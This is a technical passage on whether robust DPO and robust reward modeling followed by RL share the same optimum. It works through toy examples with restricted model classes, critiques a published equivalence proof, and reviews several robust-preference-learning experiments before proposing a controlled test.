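Even at r\*, the adversary moves weight to pairs with high label entropy, because a pair with evenly split labels has a loss of 0.693 and a pair split 90 to 10 has a loss of 0.325. But the extra weight cannot improve the fit, since r\* already predicts both splits exactly.

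The argument fails if the labels shift, because p then changes and no single reward is best under every shift. It also fails if the class does not contain r\*, because some KL terms must then be positive and the mix determines which errors the fit reduces. With finite data, the observed label shares differ from p by chance, and an adversary can magnify the difference.

### Matching reward and policy classes

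*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2025) describes RLHF as two projections. Reward fitting finds the reward in the reward class whose predicted labels are closest to the data. RL then finds the policy in the policy class with the smallest KL(π‖π_r), where π_r is the closed-form optimum for that reward. DPO makes a single projection from the labels to the policy class.

If the two classes represent the same reward functions, training a reward model first does not change the result. Swamy and colleagues first prove this without a reference policy, using log π as the implicit reward and an entropy bonus instead of the KL penalty. Their version with a reference policy also assumes that the policy class contains the policy that minimizes the DPO loss among all policies. They need this assumption because they still define matching using log π, while DPO's implicit reward is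 β log(π/π_ref), which may lie outside the reward class defined by log π.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines matching in terms of DPO's implicit reward and does not need the assumption. In this setting, the fitted reward equals the implicit reward of some policy in the policy class, up to a constant. That policy is the closed-form optimum for the fitted reward, so RL can reach it even if the true reward lies outside the reward class and the ideal policy lies outside the policy class.

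This argument does not depend on which loss selects the reward, so it still applies if we replace the ordinary preference loss with the worst-case loss over a fixed set of data distributions. Robust DPO is therefore still equivalent to robust reward modeling followed by ordinary RL when models are limited, provided that the reward and policy classes match.

### When the classes do not match

Shi and colleagues compare the two methods by their KL-regularized return under the true reward, assuming unlimited Bradley–Terry data and exact optimization:

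| Reward class contains the true reward | Policy class contains the ideal policy | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Yes | No | RLHF, or neither |
| No | Yes | DPO, or neither |
| No | No | Neither if the classes match; otherwise either |

One of their examples illustrates the second row. Responses A, B and C have rewards of 12, 12 and 0, the reference policy is uniform, and β = 1. The policy has one parameter, x, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^(x/2), e^(−x/2) and 1, so it can make A more likely than C only by making B less likely than C. Annotators prefer A and B to C equally strongly, so by symmetry the DPO loss is lowest at x = 0, where the policy answers C a third of the time. RL maximizes return, which is higher when the policy gives up one of the good responses. The optimal RL policy almost always answers A, or almost always B, and has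 a return of 10.9, compared with 8.0 for DPO.

If A and B have a reward of r instead of 12, RL also stays at x = 0 unless r is greater than 3β.

DPO does better than RLHF when the reward model is restricted instead of the policy. If the reward model can raise A's score only by lowering B's, the best-fitting reward is the same for all three responses, so RLHF returns π_ref. DPO, with an unrestricted policy, finds the ideal policy, which splits its answers between A and B.

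Shi and colleagues also consider online DPO, which collects new comparisons of the current policy's own responses. In one case, where the reward and policy classes match but are both too small, it beats both RLHF and ordinary DPO. In another, where the policy class is limited, it does not improve on ordinary DPO. These examples show that each outcome is possible but give little indication of how often it occurs. In one example for the last row, RLHF wins because its reward class contains only one function, which happens to lead to a good policy.

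### How often each pair occurs

How often each pair is compared does not affect the optimum when the policy class is realizable and the data cover every pair, but it can reverse the ranking of responses when the class is limited. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy's probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, and the reference policy gives each response equal probability.

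With β = 1, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are θ, −θ and 0, up to a constant. If nearly all comparisons are between A and C, DPO fits that gap and sets θ close to 1. This lowers the share of B, the best response, from 33 to 9 percent and the expected reward from 1 to 0.85. If nearly all comparisons are between A and B, DPO sets θ close to −0.5 and B's share rises. RL on the true reward gives θ ≈ −1 and an expected reward of 1.42, regardless of how often each pair is compared.

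If an adversary could choose any of the three pairs, the result would no longer depend on how often each pair appears. Robust DPO would then set θ to zero, because a positive θ raises the loss on A against B and a negative θ raises the loss on A against C. The policy avoids the harmful answer but stays at π_ref, well short of the RL optimum.

### One parameter for two prompts

The next example adds an adversary to a limited policy. Two equally common prompts each have two possible responses, A and B. B always has reward 0, while A has reward 2 on the first prompt and −1 on the second. The reference policy chooses A and B with equal probability, and β = 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and chooses A with probability σ(θ) on either prompt, so its implicit reward gap between A and B is always θ.

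Ordinary RL with the true rewards maximizes the average return,

(2 − 1)/2 × σ(θ) − KL(π‖π_ref).

This is the usual RL problem for a reward gap of 0.5, so θ = 0.5.

DPO fits the average label across the two prompts. A wins with probability σ(2) = 0.881 on the first prompt and σ(−1) = 0.269 on the second, an average of 0.575. The loss is lowest at θ = log(0.575/0.425) = 0.302. As in the earlier summary example, averaging labels gives strong preferences less weight than averaging rewards does.

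For robust DPO, let the adversary choose the prompt. The losses are

log(1 + e^θ) − 0.881 θ on the first prompt, and log(1 + e^θ) − 0.269 θ on the second.

The two losses are equal at θ = 0. For positive θ, the second loss is larger and increases with θ, while for negative θ, the first is larger and increases as θ falls. The worst-case loss is therefore smallest at θ = 0.

RL against the worst prompt maximizes the smaller of 2σ(θ) − KL and −σ(θ) − KL. Since σ(θ) is positive, the second prompt is always the worse one. The problem therefore becomes ordinary RL on that prompt, with a reward gap of −1, so θ = −1.

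Each of the four policies is best by its own criterion:

| Objective | θ | Answers that are A | Average preference loss | Worst-prompt preference loss | Average return | Worst-prompt return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 0.5 | 62% | 0.687 | 0.840 | 0.281 | −0.653 |
| DPO | 0.302 | 57% | 0.682 | 0.774 | 0.276 | −0.586 |
| Robust DPO | 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.250 | −0.500 |
| RL, worst prompt | −1 | 27% | 0.888 | 1.194 | 0.024 | −0.380 |

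An unrestricted policy that answered A 88 percent of the time on the first prompt and 27 percent on the second would be optimal for all four objectives. The four optima differ only because the restricted policy must treat the two prompts alike.

The value of −1 in the last row also depends on fixing B's reward at zero, which is equivalent to using a baseline that always answers B. With π_ref as the baseline, the objective for a prompt with reward gap g is (σ(θ) − 0.5) × g − KL. Moving θ away from 0 reduces the lower of the two returns, so the robust solution is θ = 0. With a baseline that always answers A, the first prompt always has the lower return, and the solution is θ = 2. The other three values of θ do not change with the baseline.

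### What the reward model can represent

In the same example, suppose the reward model also has one parameter and must assign the same gap to both prompts. Its best gap is 0.302 under the ordinary loss and 0 under the worst-prompt loss. Ordinary RL then sets θ to the same value, and both versions of the equivalence hold.

If the reward model can fit each prompt separately, it can recover the gaps of 2 and −1, which minimize both the ordinary loss and the worst-prompt loss. Ordinary RL with these gaps gives θ = 0.5, while DPO still gives 0.302 and robust DPO still gives 0.

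As with GR-DPO, the worst-prompt loss can have more than one optimum. With the second gap at −1, any first gap from about 0.33 to 4.82 is optimal, so RL can set θ anywhere from −0.34 to 1.91. With an unrestricted policy, this ambiguity would affect only the first prompt, but here it also affects the second because the prompts share θ. The optimum becomes unique if the adversary can put at most 75 percent of the weight on either prompt. Robust reward modeling followed by RL then gives θ = 0.5 exactly, while robust DPO still gives θ = 0.

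*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* proposes AuxDPO, a method for bringing DPO closer to RLHF in such cases. Under a limited policy class, rewards can share an RL optimum even if they differ by more than a constant per prompt. Here, gaps of 2 and −1 lead to the same θ as gaps of 0.5 and 0.5, because RL uses only their average. AuxDPO adds a trainable correction to each implicit reward, but allows only corrections that leave the RL optimum unchanged near π_ref. In this example, the corrections to the two gaps must sum to zero. Setting θ to 0.5 and the corrections to 1.5 and −1.5 fits all the labels, so AuxDPO finds the RL optimum.

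In general, the paper proves this only approximately, for β large enough to keep the policy near π_ref. The practical version turns the restriction into a penalty. A large network has far more parameters than the dataset has responses, so there may be no nonzero corrections that satisfy the restriction exactly on the sampled data. The theory may therefore explain only part of the method's success. The paper reports that Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the method on a general preference dataset, scored 39.3 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, compared with 27.1 percent for DPO and 25.4 percent for the starting model.

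### One-sided labels and small groups

Even with unrestricted models, a finite sample can make preferences look unanimous when they are not. If 90 percent of people prefer A to B, ten annotators will still all choose A about 35 percent of the time. Reward fitting and DPO then both increase the gap between A and B without limit, as in the earlier case of unanimous labels. A larger β does not prevent this in DPO, because the policy's log-ratio can still grow. The result therefore depends on when each procedure stops training rather than on their shared optimum.

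Shared parameters can keep the gap finite. Suppose ten prompts have one label each, seven for A and three for B. If the model has one gap for all ten prompts, the fitted gap is log(7/3), or 0.847. If it has a separate gap for each prompt, all ten grow without bound in magnitude. They still do so under an adversary who only reweights the observed comparisons, because each prompt still has a label for only one response. An adversary who can flip some labels keeps the gaps finite, as in the earlier example, where the limit was log 9.

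Reweighting can also amplify sampling error. Suppose that 70 percent of each of two groups truly prefer A, and that the model uses one reward gap for both, so the true gap is log(70/30), or 0.847. In the larger group, 630 of 900 annotators choose A, and in the smaller group 65 of 100 do, which is about one standard error too few. Plain reward fitting pools the labels and estimates a gap of 0.824. Minimizing the worst-group loss gives log(65/35), or 0.619, because the smaller group has the higher loss at every positive gap. With unlimited data, both methods would give 0.847. The worst-group objective makes the estimate less accurate here without any benefit, since the groups' true preferences are the same.

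If the groups really differ, the smaller gap may be worth the cost, but a hundred labels cannot settle which case holds.

### Responses that nobody compared

Most possible responses to a prompt don't appear in any comparison, so a trained model has to generalize to them. A reward model scores a new response from its text. DPO changes that response's probability only through parameters shared with the compared responses.

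Swamy and colleagues compared offline and online training on summarization with Pythia language models. They started the reward model and the policy from the same checkpoint and trained both on the same human comparisons. They used the DPO loss throughout to rule out differences between optimizers. Offline training used the human pairs. Online training sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and paired the best with the worst. GPT-4o judged the results and favored the models trained online by 10 to 12 percentage points across datasets of different sizes.

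The new pairs contain no new human judgments, so the gain must come from how the reward model generalizes or from how training uses its scores. On held-out comparisons, the reward model predicted labels better than a model that used log π as its reward, which did better than DPO's implicit reward. The three ranked in the same order when used to pick the best of many sampled summaries.

Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. If so, a reward model can learn a simple rule from limited data, and RL has to consider only policies that are optimal for simple rules. They tested the idea by making the two tasks more alike in complexity. With two-word summaries, online training improved on offline DPO by at most about one percentage point. Online training brought no improvement when summaries were scored by word overlap with a reference summary, a score that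 a reward model can predict only by knowing the reference. Both results fit the explanation, though changing the task also changes other things, such as the variety of possible answers.

Shi and colleagues prove this advantage in a constructed case where the model writes two tokens and the part of the reward due to the first depends on only k of its d features. A reward model can learn those k weights. A policy must choose the first token before the second, so its probabilities must also account for what it is likely to write next, which can involve all d features. With n comparisons, the squared error of a reward model trained with a standard sparsity penalty is at most of order √(k log d/n), while DPO's is at least of order d/n.

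These rates show an advantage for the reward model only on small datasets. If d = 1,000 and k = 5, the two expressions cross at about 29,000 comparisons, ignoring constants, and beyond that point the bounds no longer show an advantage. An estimator that searches for the best k features needs more computation, but its error is of order k log(d)/n, which is lower than d/n at every sample size. In experiments with GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, Shi and colleagues found that reward models predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards, especially when data were scarce.

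### Must the optimal policy favor the preferred response?

Yang and colleagues propose a different condition for the equivalence. Their Theorem 3.5 states that DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives if and only if the RLHF optimum gives the preferred response in every pair the higher probability. The condition is

log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) > −(r\*(x,y_w) − r\*(x,y_l))/β,

so it fails when the reference policy favors the worse response strongly enough. In an appendix, they acknowledge that the substitution of the policy into the reward formula is valid either way, and that the condition concerns the objectives. The test is therefore whether the two optima still coincide when the condition fails.

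For a pair with true reward gap Δ, the Bradley–Terry model gives the better response a share σ(Δ) of the labels. Writing g for the implicit reward gap, the expected DPO loss is

−σ(Δ) log σ(g) − σ(−Δ) log σ(−g).

The derivative of the loss with respect to the implicit reward gap g is σ(g) − σ(Δ), so the only minimum is at g = Δ, the implicit reward gap of the RLHF optimum. This holds whichever response that optimum favors.

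The proof of the theorem reaches the opposite conclusion because it omits the second term. It includes only the fall in loss on labels for the preferred response when that response's log-odds are raised slightly from the RLHF optimum. The same change raises the loss on labels for the other response. In the earlier example, where 80 percent of labels favor A and π_ref answers A 5 percent of the time, raising the log-odds of the RLHF optimum by 0.2 reduces the loss on labels for A from 0.223 to 0.186 and increases the loss on labels for B from 1.609 to 1.773. The average loss rises from 0.500 to 0.503.

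The step also never uses the assumption that the condition fails. If the step were valid, it would show that the RLHF optimum does not minimize the DPO loss even when the condition holds, which contradicts the other half of the theorem.

If every label for a pair favors the same response, DPO pushes the log-odds of that response over the other toward infinity, and so does RLHF with a reward model fitted to the same labels. Yang and colleagues find a difference between the two methods because they give RLHF the true reward instead of a fitted one.

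Their condition does describe when the shared optimum ranks a pair correctly. Yang and colleagues report that it fails for 45.5 percent of the pairs in a standard dataset, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference model and β = 0.1. This figure probably overstates the practical problem because it is based on the total probabilities of whole responses, and a longer response usually has a lower total probability even if the model writes it well.

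Their remedy, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds a bonus to the RLHF objective for favoring the preferred response. In the resulting loss, the implicit reward gap must exceed the true one by a margin of γ(1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)), where γ sets the strength of the bonus. With γ = 0.1, the policy in the example answers A 63 percent of the time instead of 17. CPO corrects the ranking by changing the optimum, so it does not restore the equivalence between DPO and ordinary RLHF. It still outperformed DPO when Yang and colleagues deliberately trained reference models on rejected responses, with length-adjusted win rates of 24 to 28 percent on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, compared with 15 to 17 percent for DPO.

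An adversary that perturbs the labels pulls the policy toward π_ref, as with DPO-PRO, which can reverse a correct ranking. Suppose that π_ref answers A 25 percent of the time, 80 percent of labels favor A, and β = 1. Plain DPO and ordinary RLHF both answer A 57 percent of the time. If the adversary can lower the share of labels for A to 70 percent, robust DPO and robust reward modeling followed by RL still agree exactly, but both answer A only 44 percent of the time and so favor the response that most annotators rejected.

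## What do experiments with robust DPO and robust RLHF show?

Robust methods often beat plain DPO when the test data differ from the training data. But the main experiments do not test whether robust DPO and robust RLHF have the same optimum. Such a test would need to use the same comparisons, ambiguity set and KL divergence from π_ref for both. Mandal and colleagues come closest by training both on one dataset, but they use different amounts of data and different values of β.

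### Both routes on one dataset

Mandal and colleagues take their data from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference pairs, and start from two chat models, Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B. They train reward models and DPO policies on 400,000 pairs. For robust RLHF, they run PPO on 5,000 items, with the same radius ρ in both stages. The tests measure how often a model ranks the response that annotators chose above the one they rejected. Some test pairs come from Unified-Feedback and others from datasets outside it, including MT Bench, which covers multi-turn conversations. The accuracies for Gemma-2B, in percent, are as follows:

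| ρ | Reward model, Unified-Feedback | Reward model, MT Bench | DPO, Unified-Feedback | DPO, MT Bench | PPO, Unified-Feedback | PPO, MT Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain) | 76.5 | 72.7 | 60.9 | 61.1 | 59.8 | 59.9 |
| 0.1 | 76.9 | 73.6 | 61.3 | 61.9 | 59.8 | 61.6 |
| 0.4 | 76.2 | 72.9 | 62.2 | 64.4 | 59.9 | 59.6 |
| 0.8 | 75.6 | 72.1 | 64.4 | 63.5 | 60.2 | 59.6 |
| 1.0 | 75.4 | 71.9 | 64.5 | 62.5 | 59.8 | 59.6 |

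Mandal and colleagues conclude that robust DPO does better than robust PPO outside the training distribution. Their results support this for the models they trained, but don't show that the robust DPO objective itself is better. Plain DPO already leads plain PPO by about one point on both datasets. DPO also used β = 0.1, while PPO used 0.02 or 0.03. A DPO run took about five hours and a PPO run about ten minutes, so the PPO policies may have stopped far from their optimum.

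The accuracy measure also depends on β. On RewardBench, another collection of test pairs, Mandal and colleagues count a PPO policy as correct if it gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. The implicit reward would instead compare how much each response's log-probability has changed from π_ref. Suppose that π_ref makes the rejected response e^10 times as likely as the chosen one, which can easily happen if the chosen response is longer, and that the reward gap is 0.847. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy raises the log-odds of the chosen response by 8.47, which is less than 10, so it still ranks the pair incorrectly. At β = 0.02, the log-odds rise by 42.4 and the policy ranks the pair correctly, while the implicit reward is correct at both values of β.

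This may explain part of the 16-point gap between the plain reward model and plain DPO on Unified-Feedback. With matching model classes and exact optimization, DPO's implicit reward would rank every pair as the reward model does, with or without an adversary. In the experiment, a larger radius slightly lowers the reward model's accuracy on Unified-Feedback but raises DPO's by 3.6 points. The adversary and the data are the same, so something else must cause the difference. The scoring may differ, and the reward model trained for two epochs (passes through the data) while DPO trained for one. Extra weight on high-loss pairs could help a policy that is still far from its optimum.

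An equal ρ does not guarantee equal reweighting, because the adversary in the algorithm works on one minibatch at a time. It moves a share ρ of the weight to the comparison with the highest loss, which in a batch of n comparisons then gets 1 + nρ times its usual weight. If each device computes its own weights, ρ = 0.2 gives a factor of 4.2 for reward models, which use 16 comparisons per device, and 2.6 for DPO, which uses 8. An adversary with access to all 400,000 pairs could move the same share of the weight to the worst of them. Batch size therefore affects the objective these methods optimize in practice.

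### How large are the gains?

Mandal and colleagues' robust reward models improve only modestly on the plain ones when scores are averaged over five runs. On RewardBench, Gemma's average score rises from 72.3 to 72.9 at ρ = 0.2, with standard errors of about half a point, and then falls to 61.0 at ρ = 0.4. Mandal and colleagues highlight a gain of 23.4 points on a set of math solutions, but this comes from a single run at ρ = 0.4. Over five runs at this radius, the average for all reasoning tasks is 52.1, well below the plain model's 66.8. With Mistral, no radius improves the average score.

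Robust PPO's largest reported gain on RewardBench is 10 points on reasoning, at ρ = 0.1. All of it comes from the math solutions, where accuracy rises from 14 to 38 percent. This is still below chance (50 percent), so the robust policy ranks the wrong solution higher in most cases. Accuracy falls on all six coding subsets.

Two further results suggest that PPO training was unstable. With Mistral, plain PPO scores between 31 and 42 percent on the three main test sets, while plain DPO scores between 68 and 76. Robust PPO does much better than plain PPO at ρ = 0.1 and 0.2 but not at 0.6. Mandal and colleagues also tried two ways of applying the adversary's weights to PPO. In single runs with Gemma at ρ = 0.8, scaling the rewards and advantages scored 61.0 on MT Bench, and scaling the policy loss scored 51.9. This difference between two implementations of the same objective is larger than any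 gain from robustness in the table.

The robust DPO results are more consistent. With Mistral, the best radius adds 2.7 points on Unified-Feedback, 5.1 on HHH Alignment (a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers) and 5.5 on MT Bench. These gains come from picking the best of six radii on the test data, and the best radius differs between datasets, so a developer who had to choose one radius in advance could expect somewhat smaller gains.

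### Shifted reward objectives

Xu and colleagues test WDPO and KLDPO by changing the reward between training and evaluation. In their smallest experiment, they train GPT-2 on preferences that weight fear in the text at 0.9 and anger at 0.1. They then score its output with weights that shift toward anger. Plain DPO does best near the training weights and gets worse as the weights shift, while both robust methods stay stable and outperform it.

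When the reward is a weighted average of the two emotions, this sweep contains less evidence than its many points suggest. For a fixed policy, the score is

α × (average anger) + (1 − α) × (average fear),

where α is the weight on anger. The whole line follows from two averages, and it is flat if the policy produces equal amounts of both emotions. A robust loss can bring this about by keeping the policy from moving too far toward fear, but so might a larger β or a shorter training run. The score is also an average reward, which the guarantees of WDPO and KLDPO do not cover.

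The larger experiments use prompts from the preference dataset HelpSteer2 and labels from ArmoRM, a reward model that scores text on 19 objectives. Xu and colleagues train Llama-3.2-1B on equally weighted pairs of objectives and evaluate it on five objectives, three of which were not used in training. WDPO and KLDPO beat DPO on all five for each of the three training pairs reported.

They also train on ArmoRM's overall score and test the models on a public leaderboard of tasks with checkable answers. Some gains are large. With the 8B model and τ = 0.01, KLDPO raises the score for following instructions from 0.62 to 0.75 and the score for mathematics from 0.03 to 0.22, but lowers the score for multistep reasoning from 0.44 to 0.36.

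Early stopping explains some of the differences between DPO and KLDPO for the 1B model, but not all. In mathematics, DPO matches KLDPO's score of 0.08 after two epochs, then falls to 0.06 with longer training. On instruction following, DPO scores 0.48 after two, four and six epochs, while KLDPO scores 0.53 to 0.56 after two.

A stronger KL penalty is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the leaderboard comparison varies the length of DPO training but not β. If the labels fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, KLDPO with τ = 0.005 would have the same optimum as plain DPO with β multiplied by 201. This equivalence does not apply directly here because the data contain one label per pair, but the weights at this τ vary steeply enough for a single comparison to dominate an update. Plain DPO at several larger values of β would be a useful control.

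### Robust regression with fresh samples

Sahu and Wells repeat the emotion and ArmoRM tests with DRO-REBEL, which fits reward differences instead of labels. Their comparison includes plain DPO, plain REBEL, and robust versions of both with KL and Wasserstein balls. Plain REBEL deteriorates under the emotion shift much as DPO does. The robust versions of REBEL score higher than WDPO and KLDPO, and a version with a chi-squared ball is the most stable.

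This design comes close to comparing the two routes, because REBEL uses an explicit reward and DPO does not. But REBEL also uses fresh samples, a moving reference policy and a squared loss. It trains on the size of each reward difference, while DPO trains only on which response won. Its adversary changes the data for the policy update, so the method is not robust reward modeling followed by ordinary RL. The advantage over KLDPO could come from any of these differences.

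Comparing each robust method with its plain version helps separate the effect of the adversary from the effect of choosing DPO or REBEL. If a KL ball improved both methods equally, the adversary would have the same effect on each, even if one scored higher overall. On the emotion task, the curves suggest that REBEL gains more, but Sahu and Wells average over only 64 test prompts.

In a third test, they train Llama models on HelpSteer2 prompts and evaluate them on a different preference dataset, HH-RLHF. They again report better results for DRO-REBEL. A policy wins on a pair if training increased the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one. This measures the sign of the implicit reward gap, so it does not penalize a policy for the ranking it inherited from π_ref, unlike the comparison of raw probabilities.

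### Switched labels

Kim and colleagues test DPO-PRO on UltraFeedback, a set of 60,000 preference pairs. A reward model, Eurus-7B, supplies the true probability q\* that one response beats the other. During training, the methods see this probability only after noise has mixed it with its opposite:

q = (1 − α) q\* + α (1 − q\*).

Here α is the share of switched labels. The same reward model then compares the responses of each trained Phi-3-mini model with the preferred responses in the dataset. The win rates, in percent, are as follows:

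| Method | α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3 | 27.7 | 23.2 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 |
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO outperforms the other methods at every noise level on the metrics based on the reward model. But at α = 0.3, both DPO and Dr. DPO have higher win rates and average rewards than DPO-PRO.

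The theory predicts this pattern. At α = 0.3, switching labels moves every probability closer to one half, but the better response is still more likely to be preferred. Dr. DPO enlarges the gaps again, which partly undoes the noise, while DPO-PRO shrinks them further. With ρ = 0.1, DPO-PRO's optimal gap is zero for every pair whose true probability is between about 12 and 88 percent, so it discards much of the useful signal.

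At α = 0.6, most labels are wrong, and the noisy probabilities, which all lie between 40 and 60 percent, favor the worse response in every pair. With ρ = 0.1, every DPO-PRO interval contains one half, so π_ref minimizes the robust loss. The method does best here because its optimum is to learn nothing from the data. With ρ = 0.008, DPO-PRO still learns the wrong ranking wherever the true probability is above 72 or below 28 percent, and its win rate is lower. The score of the model before preference training would be the natural comparison, since DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.1 should end up close to it.

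The reward model and GPT-4o mini, the second judge, both rank Dr. DPO first, DPO second and DPO-PRO third at α = 0.3, and both reverse that order at α = 0.6. Without noise, DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.008 scores 2.8 points above plain DPO under the reward model but half a point below it under GPT-4o mini. The reward model also supplied the training labels, so DPO-PRO's lead under it may partly reflect how closely the policy fits the peculiarities of that model's scoring.

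In the public health task, Llama 3 8B writes reward functions for allocating phone calls, and GPT-4o mini judges the results of the call policies they produce. Without added noise, DPO wins 55.0 percent of comparisons and DPO-PRO wins 35.3 percent. With label noise at α = 0.3, DPO falls to 45.0 percent and DPO-PRO rises to 63.9 percent. DPO-PRO's lead under noise fits its purpose, but there is no reason to expect switched labels to raise a robust method's win rate by almost 29 points. Variation between training runs or test samples is a more likely cause.

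### Groups and uncertain rewards

Ramesh and colleagues trained a language model on survey answers from several countries and found that group-robust training improved results for the worst-off groups. Each prompt named the group, so an unrestricted policy would have gained nothing from the reweighting. The improvement must therefore come from shared parameters, limited data or incomplete training. This result supports reweighting as a way to train limited models, but it does not show that the robust objective has a better optimum for an unrestricted policy.

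Liu and colleagues trained models in the Zephyr series and reported better chat performance with RPO than with DPO. This result supports the imitation term, but it does not show whether the term helps by representing an adversary over rewards or just by preserving good responses, since both explanations give the same loss. Changing the baseline from the preferred responses to π_ref would be more informative, because the worst-case theory predicts how the policy should change.

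Ahmed and colleagues test an explicit reward adversary in a gridworld, a small environment in which an agent moves between squares and chooses safe or risky actions. Some actions appear in far more comparisons than others, and the robust policy gives risky actions less probability where the data are sparse, as the theory predicts. With twice the original randomness in the environment, the robust policy gets a return of 0.609, compared with 0.570 for DPO, and violates constraints 73 percent less often. But the ambiguity set contains only reward errors, so the guarantee does not cover this test of greater randomness.

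The language-model experiment reweights the outputs of a trained DPO model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, without retraining. Accuracy on preference pairs is 58 percent before and after. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 48 to 67 percent, so the test could miss a change of several points. The reweighting may also have no effect on accuracy, because the weights depend on how ambiguous each pair is, and equal weights for both responses would cancel. The reported gap in log-probability between chosen and rejected responses rises from 21.97 to 23.05 at the strongest setting, but giving ambiguous prompts less weight in the average could produce such a rise without changing any ranking.

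### Reweighting during RL

*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* applies the adversary within PPO. It builds on Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), which rewards each token according to how much more likely a DPO-trained model makes it than π_ref does. The robust version, DRTO, divides each response into spans and gives more weight to spans with a high PPO loss.

Llama3-8B trained on 10,000 math examples using DRTO with a chi-squared ball scores 22.4 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 18.0 percent using RTO. On grade-school problems, it scores 78.7 percent with DRTO and 73.2 percent with RTO. Each result comes from one training run. The difference on MATH-500 is 22 problems, or about 1.7 standard errors assuming the two scores are independent.

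An ablation removes the token rewards and adds the reweighting to ordinary PPO. The chi-squared version scores 4.2 points higher than PPO on the grade-school problems but 2.8 points lower on MATH-500, so reweighting alone does not explain the gain on the harder problems. When the training and test problems both come from the grade-school set, robust and ordinary RTO score within half a point of each other.

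With Qwen3-8B on the LiveCodeBench coding benchmark, the KL version of DRTO scores 40.5 percent. That is 2.7 points above RTO and 16.4 above DPO, but the same as supervised fine-tuning, so its advantage over DPO may come from avoiding damage that DPO does to the model. The experiments don't include robust DPO, so they provide evidence about whether reweighting helps PPO, but not about whether the change of variables still works under a robust objective.

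### A test that would isolate the objective

A decisive comparison would start with a problem small enough to solve exactly. Take two equally common prompts, each with two responses, A and B. On the clear prompt, 90 percent of labels favor A, and on the close prompt 55 percent do. Let π_ref choose A and B equally often, and give both routes the exact label shares and DPO-PRO's intervals with ρ = 0.04. Except where the table gives another value, β = 1:

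| Procedure | A on the clear prompt | A on the close prompt | Average KL from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 90% | 55% | 0.187 |
| Plain DPO, β = 1.335 | 83.8% | 53.8% | 0.127 |
| Robust DPO | 84% | 50% | 0.127 |
| Robust reward modeling, then RL | 84% | 50% | 0.127 |
| Worst-case return, baseline always B | 84% | 45% | 0.129 |

Robust DPO and robust reward modeling followed by RL must agree here to numerical precision, so any larger difference means the code contains an error. The last row is a check that the test can detect a different objective. The baseline in that row always answers B because, with two responses, using π_ref as the baseline would give the robust DPO policy again.

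Plain DPO with β = 1.335 has the same KL as robust DPO with β = 1, so comparing the two separates the effect of robustness from that of a stronger KL penalty. When both methods use β = 1, they differ by 6 points on the clear prompt and 5 on the close one. At equal KL, they differ by 0.2 and 3.8 points. Most of the change on the clear prompt therefore comes from staying closer to π_ref, while most of the change on the close prompt comes from how the adversary treats uncertain labels.

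The same ambiguity set can then go into both pipelines for a language model. DPO-PRO's intervals suit this better than a total variation ball because they apply to each pair separately and do not depend on the minibatch. A known reward function should generate the labels, so that the true return of each policy is measurable. Starting from one checkpoint and one set of pairs, the experiment would train three robust policies:

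1. Robust DPO on the original pairs.
2. A robust reward model followed by PPO.
3. A robust reward model whose predicted probabilities replace the labels in plain DPO, on the same pairs.

The third procedure uses a separate reward model but no new responses. If its results match those of robust DPO and PPO's do not, the difference comes from sampling new responses or from the PPO optimizer. If its results differ from those of robust DPO, either the reward model and the policy can represent different rewards, or training stopped too early.

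Experimenters need to run each procedure with and without the robust objective, at several values of β, so they can compare policies at equal KL, measured on new samples. They should choose the radius on a separate validation set that has its own distribution shift. Several training runs would show how much results vary by chance. The test set must also be large. If two policies have win rates near 50 percent and are tested on separate prompts, a two-point difference reaches two standard errors only with about 5,000 prompts per policy.

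The main result would be how much robustness improves DPO and PPO, each compared with its non-robust version at equal KL. PPO might beat DPO both with and without an adversary because it trains on fresh samples. If the margin is the same in both cases, the adversary has not changed the relation between the two methods.
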